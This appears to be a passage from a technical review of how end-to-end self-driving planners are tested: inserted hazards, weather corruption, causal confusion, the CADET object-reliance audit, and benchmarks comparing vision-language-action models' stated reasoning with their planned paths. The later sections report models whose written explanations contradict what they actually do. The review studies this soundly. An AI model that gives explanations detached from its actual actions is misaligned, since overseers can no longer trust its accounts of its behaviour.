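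These scores are still a poor test of how weather affects a planner's response to a hazard. For most of an ordinary drive there is nothing to hit, so the collision rates are mostly below 1% even in thick snow. The reference path was also recorded by a driver in clear weather. A planner that slows from 10 to 8 metres per second in snow is six metres behind the recorded position after three seconds, which increases its path error even though slowing was sensible.

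A tester can avoid this problem by combining the two kinds of edit. They insert the cart into many recordings, keep those in which the planner avoids it in clear weather, and then add fog in steps. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) has three strengths each of snow, rain, fog and brightness, which would suit this test. If the planner avoids the cart in light fog and hits it only in thick fog, the fault is fragility. The tester should also repeat the foggy scenes without the cart to check that fog alone doesn't change the planner's path.

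The result may also depend on the software that adds the fog. Fang and colleagues found that SparseDrive collided more often in snow (0.49%) than in fog (0.12%). *GraphWorld* (2026), which uses another set of corrupted nuScenes images, reports the reverse order for the same planner, with 0.30% in snow and 0.36% in fog. The two studies may also differ in severity and scoring, but results from only one version of fog are weak evidence of how a planner will drive in real fog.

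### Traces of the edit

An erased car can leave its shadow on the road, and an inserted pedestrian may lack one. The planner could respond to either flaw. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from recordings as part of a test of models that state reasons for their driving. They asked five people to rate the results of three removal tools on a five-point scale. The tool that also removed shadows, reflections and glare averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. They also discarded any scene in which the object was still recognisable, for example from the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

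Their edits cover several cameras and moments. One of the models needed 1,332 masks (outlines of the area to erase) for 157 objects, or more than eight images per object. Luo and colleagues edited the camera views of one moment together but kept the planners' historical information unchanged. If a planner also uses earlier images and those stay unedited, the hazard appears only in the latest one. A planner that reacts to a new object only after a second or third image would then fail, although this caution might be reasonable on the road.

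Luo and colleagues also relied on the reviewing model to detect when a hazard's position differed slightly between cameras, because the editing process had no separate geometric check. To gauge the effect of an edit, Manalu and colleagues divide the resulting change in the path by the change from blanking the cameras entirely. If blanking barely moves the path, the planner makes little use of its cameras in that scene, and we can learn little about an inserted hazard from a small response to it.

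### Hazards placed by a model

In *ExceptionDrive*, one model chooses the hazard's position, another draws the hazard, and software based on BEVFormer, which converts camera images into a top-down map, estimates the corners of the region it occupies on the ground. The researchers compared each region with the intended position, the camera views and the task. An error of half a metre can still make a narrow miss look like an intrusion, especially for distant objects, because a small error in the image corresponds to a large one on the road.

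The region also stays in place, although a real hazard may move. If the planner slows to pass behind a crossing pedestrian, its path may cross the region two seconds later, when the pedestrian would have left, and the measure would still count this as unsafe. If the hazard were a collapsed road surface, the same path would be a real failure. Testers should therefore interpret the results for moving and fixed hazards separately.

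Some inserted hazards may also be too close to avoid, as in the simulated collisions described earlier. Luo and colleagues' selection rules cover road layout and available space, but their main text mentions no check of braking distance. In such cases, the correct response might have been to slow down earlier. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of driving slowly past parked cars because a child could appear, a case where the image doesn't contain the information the driver needs. Editing a child into one moment of a recording tests how the vehicle reacts to the child, but not whether it was already driving as cautiously as it should have been.

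### One plan at a time

All the planner scores above from *ExceptionDrive* and from corrupted nuScenes images are open-loop. On the road, the planner would produce a new path a fraction of a second later. If a vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, a three-second plan at constant speed covers 24 metres and enters the hazard region. But the vehicle needs less than five metres to stop from that speed on a dry road, so it can wait almost two seconds before braking. A planner that reacts half a second late would stop in time but still count towards the Unsafe Rate.

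The test can also wrongly pass a vehicle that would drift towards the hazard as it followed successive plans, because it only requires a planned path to clear the hazard by a set metre. Luo and colleagues therefore claim to measure local compliance with a hazard, not closed-loop safety.

Fang and colleagues include one closed-loop case, in which UniAD drove in a simulator with corrupted images. Another vehicle cut in, and the two sideswiped each other. With the self-adjustment switched on, UniAD finished the route without a collision. One pair of runs can't establish a rate, but it shows that the fault can persist through repeated replanning. A tester who finds an intrusion on an edited recording can check whether the fault persists in the same way by rebuilding the scene in a simulator.

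Even with perfect edits, an end-to-end planner that fails to detect an inserted pedestrian can plan the same path as one that detects the pedestrian but does not use the detection.

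## Removing objects from the planner's internal representation

A tester can check whether a planner uses a detected object by deleting the detection inside the software without changing the camera images. This kind of test grew out of research on causal confusion, a fault of models that learn to drive by copying recorded drivers. Such a model learns what usually accompanied a driver's actions, which may not be what caused them.

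### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a thought experiment in which two models of the same design learn from the same drives. One model's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other model gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both models reproduce the recorded driving well. On the road, the model with the masked dashboard starts braking for a pedestrian, but the model that sees the dashboard doesn't, because it brakes only if the light is already on.

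This fault can be almost invisible in recordings. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, the light may be off in only the first of the 30 images, and a model that brakes whenever the light is on is right in the other 29. The light and the braking occur together because both result from the hazard on the road, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats as their hidden common cause. When the model drives by itself, no human presses the brake, so the light stays off.

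De Haan and colleagues tell engineers to look for one symptom, a model that drives worse when it has more information. They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V that compared two models, identical except that only one received the vehicle's past positions. The model with past positions predicted the recorded actions better (an error of 0.83 against 0.99), but it drove little more than half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

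To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues train one model on random subsets of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the best score. In a version of the video game Pong that displayed the player's previous action as a number, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. They tested the method only on games and simple control tasks. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features, and the 30 features in the Pong test already allow about a billion subsets. The method avoids trying them all by estimating each feature's contribution separately, but this can fail when two features matter only in combination.

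### Planning with blank images

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple planning network that used the vehicle's speed and past path but no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, its planning scores were similar to those of planners that use perception, and its average path error was about 20% lower.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it. This left the network with only a driving command and the vehicle's own motion, known as ego status. It still achieved an average path error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, an end-to-end planner that uses cameras. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres. Such simple strategies do well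 partly because the vehicle is driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data.

They then altered VAD's own inputs. The table includes a measure they introduced, the share of planned paths that cross the road's edge.

| Input to VAD | Path error | Collision rate | Paths crossing the road edge | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Images with added snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
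| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank camera images, VAD detected nothing, yet its path error rose by only nine centimetres. The cameras still made some difference, since the collision rate rose by about 60% and the rate of crossing the road edge rose by half.

The large errors after a change of speed are harder to interpret, because a vehicle starting from rest could not cover the recorded distance. At 8 metres per second, the recorded vehicle travels 24 metres in three seconds, while one that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared travels nine. Even a perfect planner would therefore score badly if a tester set its speed input to zero. The results with blank images are better evidence that VAD made little use of the scene.

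Later planners depend somewhat less on the speed input. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveAD, a planner with one branch that receives no ego status and so has to plan from the scene. Setting the speed to zero raised AdaptiveAD's path error from 0.47 to 4.08 metres and VAD's from 0.61 to 5.54. In closed-loop simulation, the same change lowered AdaptiveAD's driving score from 49 to 20 and VAD's from 44 to 15.

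*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. Its example is a planner trained on recordings in which other vehicles brake mostly at intersections. Such a planner may slow at empty intersections and react sluggishly when a vehicle brakes elsewhere. The method sorts the features of the training scenes into a few typical contexts and reduces the influence of whatever the context alone would predict. With the speed set to zero, the new planner's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, while the error of the small version of VAD it was based on rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. In absolute terms, the error rose less for both new planners than for VAD. But all four errors grew to about nine times their starting values, so the planners still rely heavily on the speed input.

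Researchers disagree about how useful open-loop scores are, given these findings. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are still meaningful and that the problem is the test data and the measures. The results of Li and colleagues partly support this. Their network without cameras had the same collision rate as a version of UniAD with access to ego status (0.37%), but its paths crossed the road edge nearly twice as often (2.93% against 1.59%). Measuring road-edge crossings therefore revealed a difference that the collision rate had missed, but it still didn't show which objects either planner was using.

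### From influence to reliance

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), working at research institutes that include one run by the carmaker Geely, developed CADET to find out which objects a trained planner uses. The method removes one detected object at a time, measures how far the planned path moves, and compares this with whether the object could physically affect the vehicle. It leaves the planner's parameters unchanged, whereas AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD required training a new planner.

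CADET works only if the planner stores each detected object as a separate bundle of numbers, known as a query. The planner must also supply the object's position, speed, class and detection confidence. Let a be the path that the planner chooses with all its queries, and a₋ᵢ the path it chooses without query i. The path shift rᵢ and the influence Iᵢ are

rᵢ = ‖a − a₋ᵢ‖ and Iᵢ = rᵢ / (largest shift caused by any object in the scene).

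The most influential object therefore always has an influence of 1. Physical plausibility, written ρᵢ, is an estimate of whether the object could matter:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the detection confidence, and πᵢ is the overlap between the vehicle's corridor and the object's present and predicted positions. Urgency, τᵢ, is 1 minus the time to collision divided by a maximum time, limited to values between 0 and 1. The class weight ωᵢ is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Reliance combines influence and plausibility:

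reliance = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ).

The term σᵢ measures how much the object's influence varies between environments such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that variation. CADET sets an object's reliance to zero if ρᵢ is at least 0.6, to avoid masking objects that clearly matter. It then masks any object whose reliance exceeds 0.5 and has the planner choose a new path.

Suppose a vehicle is following another past a mailbox and a tree. In this invented example, the lead vehicle is three seconds from a collision, the maximum time is six seconds, all class weights are 1, and σ is zero.

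| | Lead vehicle | Mailbox | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path shift when removed | 4.0 m | 3.6 m | 0.2 m |
| Influence | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Detection confidence | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overlap with the corridor | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Urgency | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Reliance | 0 (protected) | 0.86 | 0.05 |

CADET flags only the mailbox. A rule based on influence alone would also flag the lead vehicle, which affects the planner even more than the mailbox does. If the rule considered only plausibility, it would flag the tree, which has almost no effect on the planner.

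The removal step can also help explain why a vehicle failed to stop for a person pushing a cart. If the object list contains no person, perception has failed. If it lists the person correctly but removing the entry doesn't change the path, the planner isn't using the detection. If the path changes, the planner responds to the person but too weakly or in the wrong way.

### Three tests and the faults they suggest

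Guo and colleagues also define three tests of a planner's responses. The tests change only the planner's list of objects, not the images, so they are easy to run and exactly repeatable.

The first test removes or adds irrelevant objects, which should not change the plan. Its score is 1 minus the average normalised distance between the paths before and after the change. The second alters a relevant object, for example by making the lead vehicle brake. Its score is the share of cases in which the plan changes in the expected direction. The third changes the general conditions, for example from day to night, and is scored like the first because the plan should stay the same.

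| Change | Expected plan | Fault suggested by a wrong response | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or add an irrelevant object | Unchanged | Shortcut | The planner may misjudge the object, or respond to it as well as to the real cause |
| Make the lead vehicle brake | Slower | Misunderstanding | The planner may be fragile at that speed or distance, or be using a shortcut instead of the lead vehicle |
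| Change day to night | Unchanged | Fragility | The planner may use brightness as a shortcut, or may be right to slow down |

The match between tests and faults is only approximate. In the table above, the planner responds to both the mailbox and the lead vehicle, so the mailbox adds needless caution but doesn't replace the real cause. To establish a shortcut, the tester would need to remove the lead vehicle and see whether the mailbox alone still makes the automated vehicle slow down. One missed response to a braking vehicle doesn't establish a misunderstanding until the tester has varied other features and compared the results with the earlier decision table.

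The score for the braking test counts any change in the right direction, so a planner can pass and still hit the vehicle ahead. The coarse "slow down" rules described earlier have the same weakness.

The night test is the weakest of the three for diagnosing fragility. It works on objects the planner has already detected, so it can't show whether the cameras would detect them in the dark. The mock planners Guo and colleagues tested all scored at least 0.99, so the test hardly distinguished between them. It would also penalise slower driving at night, which can be correct, as explained earlier.

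### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Real recordings have no labels showing which objects a planner is wrong to use. Guo and colleagues therefore generated 400 simple scenes in sunny, rainy and night conditions and wrote a mock planner with known faults. The planner correctly braked for vehicles and pedestrians in or entering its path, but it also braked whenever a mailbox was present, and for billboards in sunny scenes only. Of the roughly 1,800 objects in the scenes, the planner wrongly relied on about 265.

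| Object | Mean plausibility | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pedestrian | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Billboard | 0.00 | 0.25 |

On average, the mailbox had more influence than the vehicles and pedestrians, so influence alone could not identify it as irrelevant. CADET's flags had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.89, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.92.

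| Rule for flagging objects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The last rule in the table assumes that a real cause has the same effect everywhere. It failed because the mailbox made the planner brake in all three environments, while some proper responses varied, such as extra caution around pedestrians at night. This is the main argument for the physical estimate, since no comparison within the training data will distinguish a real cause from a shortcut that works everywhere in those data.

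When Guo and colleagues added noise to the positions, speeds and detection confidences, CADET's F1 score stayed at 0.90 or above, and no other rule scored above 0.58. They also tested CADET on three more mock planners. It scored 0.96 on a planner with strong shortcuts but only 0.61 on one with weak shortcuts, largely because it misses objects whose influence is below the threshold.

The benchmark favours CADET to some extent. The mock planner brakes properly for objects in its path with a short time to collision, and CADET's plausibility estimate uses the same two properties. The planted shortcuts involve fixed objects that nearly always stand beside the road, where the estimate is close to zero. A score of 0.92 shows that the method works when its physical assumptions hold, but it is little evidence of how the method performs in scenes where a roadside object really matters.

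### A stability test that always passes

Masking the flagged objects should make the planner more stable. Guo and colleagues point out that a tester can't always confirm this by deleting the irrelevant objects and checking whether the path moves. Suppose the tester masks every object with a plausibility below 0.2, then tests the planner by deleting those same objects. The planner has already lost them, so the deletion changes nothing and the score is exactly 1, even if every plausibility estimate is wrong.

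They replaced this check with two others. The first deletes objects that the scene generator placed well to the side of the road and kept still, and it doesn't use the plausibility estimate. The second adds a new irrelevant object to the scene and runs the whole procedure again, including the flagging and masking.

| Masking rule | Obvious check | Deleting known irrelevant objects | Adding an irrelevant object | Share of objects masked |
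|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | – |
| Low plausibility | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

Even on the two better checks, the crude rule of masking every implausible object was more stable than CADET. It did this by removing two thirds of the objects, most of which the planner had never used. Like any test for "no change", a stability score needs a second score for relevant objects. In the braking test, the planner responded correctly in 69% of cases both with and without CADET's masking. Masking every high-influence object reduced this to 17%, because it removed many of the vehicles the planner needed.

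Masking changed the path most in a scene where three objects beside the road had limited the planned distance to 23.0 metres. After CADET masked them, the plan covered 35.9 metres of clear road.

### Auditing SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues audited a real planner, SparseDrive, on 81 moments from nuScenes, with about 50 detected objects in each. They computed the detections once, set one object's numbers to zero, and reran only the planning part. The table gives the average change in the path relative to the size of the original plan.

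| Objects removed one at a time | Relative change in the path |
|---|---|
| Plausible objects (ρ at least 0.6), average | 0.046 |
| Implausible objects (ρ below 0.2), average | 0.005 |
| Most influential implausible object at each moment, average | 0.048 |

The ratio between the first two figures, calculated before rounding, is about 9.5, so SparseDrive depended mainly on objects that could matter. But at some moments a single implausible object moved the plan as much as an average plausible one. On a 20-metre path, a relative change of 0.048 moves the endpoint by about a metre if the shift grows steadily along the path.

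The third figure makes the two groups look more similar than they are. It is the average of the largest effect at each moment, selected from dozens of implausible objects, whereas the figure for plausible objects is an ordinary average. A fairer comparison would use the most influential plausible object at each moment. The same selection effect weakens the paper's finding that flagged objects had a higher average influence (0.056) than plausible ones (0.041 in that comparison), because CADET flags objects partly for their high influence.

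CADET can also flag an object when little is wrong, because the most influential object at any moment has an influence of 1, even if removing it moves the path by only a centimetre. If that object is a parked car well away from the vehicle's path, CADET will flag it. In that comparison, only 64 objects counted as plausible, so at least 17 of the 81 moments had no plausible object. A tester can avoid flagging such small effects by also requiring a minimum path shift, such as 30 centimetres.

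Masking the flagged objects had little effect on the standard scores.

| Version of SparseDrive | Path error | Collision rate | Stability | Objects flagged per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.89 m | 0.00% | 0.887 | – |
| Objects with high influence masked | 0.99 m | 0.16% | 0.881 | 2.26 |
| Objects flagged by CADET masked | 0.96 m | 0.08% | 0.896 | 1.63 |

Guo and colleagues conclude from the change of less than 0.1 metres that path error doesn't show what a planner relies on. This is plausible, and *SparseDrive* (2024), the paper that introduced the planner, had already acknowledged that open-loop evaluation can't fully represent a model's performance. But the experiment supports the conclusion only weakly. Masking one or two objects moved most plans only slightly, so any score based on the path would have changed little. An average error can also hide larger shifts that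 cancel out, as in the deletion tests on recordings. Reporting how far each plan moved would reveal those shifts.

The evidence that masking improved SparseDrive is also weak. Stability rose by only 0.009, and for real scenes Guo and colleagues had to use the obvious check, which favours the masked version. Path error and collisions both rose slightly, though with only 81 moments tested, the rise in collisions could be due to chance. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether masking would make the vehicle drive better.

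Guo and colleagues also cleared the planner's memory of earlier images each time to keep the moments independent, so the planner wasn't running as it normally would. Its path error before any modification was 0.89 metres, compared with the 0.61 metres Tang and colleagues list for SparseDrive on the full validation set. The smaller set of scenes may explain part of the difference. But a planner without its memory may also rely more on the current image, so the audit should be repeated with the memory switched on.

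### Objects the audit misses or misjudges

CADET starts from the perception system's list of objects, so it can't flag objects perception missed. If the child in the yellow raincoat is missing from the list, there is no entry to remove, and the audit may report no fault while the vehicle drives towards the child. An error in an entry also carries over into the plausibility estimate. If perception places a pedestrian on the pavement when they are actually in the road, CADET may treat a proper response to that pedestrian as a shortcut.

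Low detection confidence can have the same effect. Suppose a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path at dusk, and perception detects them with 0.35 confidence. With a class weight of 1, their plausibility is at most 0.35, too low for protection. If the planner is braking mainly for this pedestrian, their influence is 1 and their reliance is at least 0.65, so CADET flags and masks them. Guo and colleagues write that their rule guarantees protection for physically plausible objects, but this holds only for objects that perception detects confidently. In a simulator, a tester can avoid both problems by calculating plausibility from the true object list. On the road, it would be safer to use the flags for diagnosis and not mask anything while the vehicle is driving.

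The physical rule also misses cues that a careful driver would use. A construction worker who stands still beside the lane with a stop sign has no overlap with the vehicle's corridor and no time to collision, so the worker's plausibility is zero. If the vehicle correctly waits for the worker to turn the sign, CADET counts this as reliance on an irrelevant object, and masking the worker could make the vehicle drive on. CADET could also flag a planner for slowing beside a parked bus that may hide children. People would have to review the flagged objects, or mark the relevant ones beforehand as they did for the deletion tests on recordings.

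The audit of SparseDrive covered only road users and other detected objects, not the speed input. Yet the experiments with blank images and altered speeds suggest that many end-to-end planners depend most on speed. A planner could ignore every irrelevant object and still plan mainly from the vehicle's speed. A tester can check for this by separately blanking the cameras and changing the speed input, as Li and colleagues did.

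Removing objects one at a time also misses causes that act together, such as two pedestrians who block the same lane. It can miss shortcuts that depend on many objects, such as slowing whenever a street has many parked cars, because each car contributes too little. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan a test for groups of objects.

The SparseDrive audit also did not use the term for variation between environments, because a single moment gives only one estimate of each object's influence. In a separate test with 2,000 artificial objects, CADET found 77% of environment-dependent shortcuts with this term and 19% without it. An audit of single moments may therefore miss many shortcuts like the billboard that mattered only in sunshine.

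A large path shift may not mean that the planner was using the object. Setting a query to zero gives the planner an input it may never have received in training, and that alone may move the path. A simple check is to replace the query with an average one and repeat the measurement. If the path moves by three metres with zeros and by ten centimetres with the average, most of the apparent influence comes from the method of removal. A small shift can also mislead, since the planner's other stored features may still contain information about the removed object.

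## Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its driving

An end-to-end planner may have no object list for a tester to read or edit, but a vision-language-action model can describe the scene in words. Reading this description seems to be a quicker check than removing objects one at a time. Suppose such a model keeps driving when a person pushes a loaded cart across the road. If its text mentions "a parked trailer", the fault looks like a misunderstanding in perception. If the text reads "a person with a cart is crossing, so I should stop", the model seems to have understood the scene, and the fault seems to lie in its path planning.

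Both conclusions assume that the path depends on the text. Many of these models write their reasoning before the path, which allows the reasoning to influence the path but doesn't guarantee that it does. The images could produce both the text and the path, just as the hazard caused both the brake light and the braking in the example of causal confusion. The text could also come from the images while the path comes from the vehicle's past motion. A correct explanation can accompany a correct manoeuvre in all of these cases.

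The way researchers prepare the training data adds to the doubt. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples, from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. They gave GPT-4.1 the images, the true positions of objects and the path the human driver went on to take, and had it explain the driver's decision. They instructed it to write as if it were predicting and not to reveal that it had been given the future path. People reviewed about 5,000 examples and found only two that needed replacing. The explanations are therefore plausible, but GPT-4.1 wrote them to fit a manoeuvre it had already been given. A model trained to imitate them learns to write plausible explanations, which may have little to do with how it chooses its own path.

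### Training with and without reasons

Song and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters. A full training example includes images from eight cameras and text giving the vehicle's current velocity, its motion over the past three seconds and a navigation target. The model writes its reasoning, then the vehicle's path for the next three seconds. Other versions left out the reasoning, the images or parts of the text. The researchers tested each version on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. In the closed-loop tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the vehicle.

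| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion text and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, but no past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning, but no motion text or navigation target | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The version without images or reasoning drove as well as the complete one. If each scenario counts once, the two collision rates amount to about 69 and 60 collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, gave the same result. The version without images scored 95 in closed-loop scenarios where the vehicle waits for a pedestrian to cross, although it could not detect the pedestrian. Its text probably described a vehicle that was already slow or stationary, so continuing that way was correct.

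The large loss without the motion text is weaker evidence of a shortcut, for much the same reason as VAD's large errors when its speed input is set to zero. The images show a single moment, so a model can't determine the vehicle's speed without the text.

Changing the complete model's inputs after training gives more useful evidence. When Song and colleagues replaced the images with a contradictory scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. It was also 92.4 when they replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario. Cropping the images and adding noise lowered it to 91.9. These tests scored only the path, so they don't show whether the model's descriptions changed with the images.

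Attention, a measure of how heavily a model weights each part of its input, suggests that the reasoning depended on the images more than the path did. In the last layer of a version with further training, the images received 11.5% of the attention while the model wrote its reasoning but only 1.8% while it wrote the path. While the model wrote the path, its reasoning still received 19.4%, compared with 27.0% for the motion and navigation text. Attention alone therefore doesn't rule out that the reasoning influenced the path, and the replacement test is better evidence.

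### Shifting the reported motion

To measure how closely a path follows the motion text, Song and colleagues add a false sideways component to the vehicle's reported velocity and leave the images unchanged. The added component is a fraction δ of the vehicle's speed v. If p and p̃ are the endpoints planned before and after the change, and T is the length of the plan, the relative shift is

‖p − p̃‖ / (δ · v · T).

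At 8 metres per second and δ = 0.1, the sideways drift given in the text is 0.8 metres per second, or 2.4 metres over three seconds. A planner that relied on the images should hardly change its path, while one that simply continued that drift would shift its endpoint by 2.4 metres, a relative shift of 1.

They applied this probe to 300 scenarios, using the version that had received further training by reinforcement learning.

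| Added sideways velocity, as a share of speed | Average shift of the endpoint | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 8% | 3.75 m | 2.04 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

These paths moved in the direction of the false drift, and from 6% upwards they moved further than the drift would have carried the vehicle. Some reaction to the false velocity would be reasonable, since a vehicle that really is drifting has to correct its course, but a correction would bring it back towards its lane.

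The larger offsets may be unlike anything in the training data. In the DriveMind example that the paper prints in full, the sideways velocity is about 3% of the forward velocity, so the shifts at offsets of 10% and 30% might partly reflect fragility to unusual text. The 2% offset largely avoids this problem, and the endpoint still moved as far as expected from the false drift. GPT-4o, which had no extra training on driving, had a relative shift of 1.35 at an offset of 10%.

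The clearest example is a vehicle waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. With the correct text, the model's reasoning and path both had the vehicle stay still. After the researchers added a sideways velocity, the reasoning still identified the red light and the pedestrians and concluded that the vehicle should remain stopped, but the path swerved to the side. It is less certain what a real vehicle would do, because a stationary car can't slide sideways. The formula would also add no sideways velocity at a speed of zero, so either the vehicle was still rolling or the researchers used a different offset for this case.

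In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the vehicle's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction, but in every output they inspected, the stated reasoning still supported the original direction. The vehicle's past motion is what this report calls a shortcut. It usually matches what the driver does next, and the planned path follows it even when the scene requires something else.

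Rewarding better descriptions did not remove the shortcut. Song and colleagues trained a version with a reward for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and road users. Its reasoning mentioned more than 70% of them on average, but a 10% offset still moved the endpoint by 5.77 metres.

### Paired answers and paths

*CausalDriveBench* compares answers and paths using questions about changes to a recorded scene. The questions have four levels, based on a hierarchy devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The examples below concern a vehicle passing a green light.

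| Level | Example | Average accuracy of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which objects are causing the vehicle to proceed? | 48% |
| Association | What tends to occur when the vehicle proceeds? | 44% |
| Intervention | What would change if the light turned red? | 60% |
| Counterfactual | The vehicle proceeded. Would it have done so if the light had been red? | 55% |

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about nuScenes recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a diagram of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams. A later audit found errors in three of 365 questions.

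For 1,000 of the questions, the change should alter the vehicle's driving, and the benchmark includes a reference path for the changed scene. Of these paths, 209 are for intervention questions and cover the next three seconds. The other 791 are for counterfactual questions and cover the past two seconds, which is an unusual task for a planner. The table shows results for the ten driving models and three general-purpose models, with path error given as the average distance from the reference.

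| Model | Correct answers | Path error, original scene | Path error, intervention | Path error, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m | 4.91 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m | 2.97 m |
| Qwen3-VL (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m | 3.58 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 4.34 m | 4.61 m |
| InternVL-3.5 (general) | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 4.81 m | 4.18 m |
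| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 4.73 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 1.96 m |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m | 1.97 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | 4.53 m | 3.35 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 1.57 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 1.70 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 5.07 m | 2.12 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m | 2.48 m |

Random guessing would answer 45.8% of the questions correctly, because most are yes-or-no. Four models scored lower, partly because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong.

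A model can answer correctly for the wrong reason. For one type of association question, the right answer is often "no". SimLingo got 72% of these questions right despite its low overall score, while ImpromptuVLA got 27%. The paper attributes this to a bias towards answering "no" in the weaker models. A tester who asks yes-or-no questions about a failure should therefore include equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no".

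### Checking the claim of no correlation

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites the benchmark as evidence that the accuracy of a model's causal answers is uncorrelated with the accuracy of its paths. The benchmark does report this, with a correlation of −0.1 in its main text and approximately zero in an appendix. But the answers it scores are mostly about causes and changes to the scene, while the path error is measured in the original scene.

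The table's other columns allow a closer comparison. The correlation between correct answers and path error is −0.10 for the original scene, +0.30 for interventions and +0.67 for counterfactuals. A higher path error is worse, so the positive correlations mean that models with more correct answers tended to produce worse paths.

With only 13 models, none of these figures is precise. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.62 to +0.48, which is consistent with a fairly strong correlation in either direction, so "uncorrelated" is too firm a conclusion. The interval for the counterfactual figure runs from +0.19 to +0.89, but this doesn't mean that understanding makes driving worse, because the general-purpose models answer well and have had no special training in planning paths. Among the ten driving models alone, the correlation is +0.54, and its interval includes zero.

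To diagnose a single model, a tester needs to know whether it plans better in the scenes it answers correctly, which a comparison between models doesn't show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of questions correctly and plans 20% of paths correctly. If 20% of its paths are right after both correct and wrong answers, its answers don't help predict whether its path is right. If 30% are right after correct answers and 5% after wrong ones, its answers do help, yet the overall scores are the same. The benchmark's pairs make it possible to check for such a link, though finding one would not show that the answer caused the path.

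The benchmark also graded whether each path changed in the required direction. WiseAD did best, with the required change in 49% of cases, although it answered only 39% of all questions correctly. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 99% of cases. Path error can't replace this grading, because a model that plans accurately in the original scene and then doesn't respond to the change will end up far from the new reference path. RecogDrive's error rose from 1.19 to 4.30 metres under interventions, and the paper partly classes it as a model that swerves wildly, but its path stayed the same in 89% of cases.

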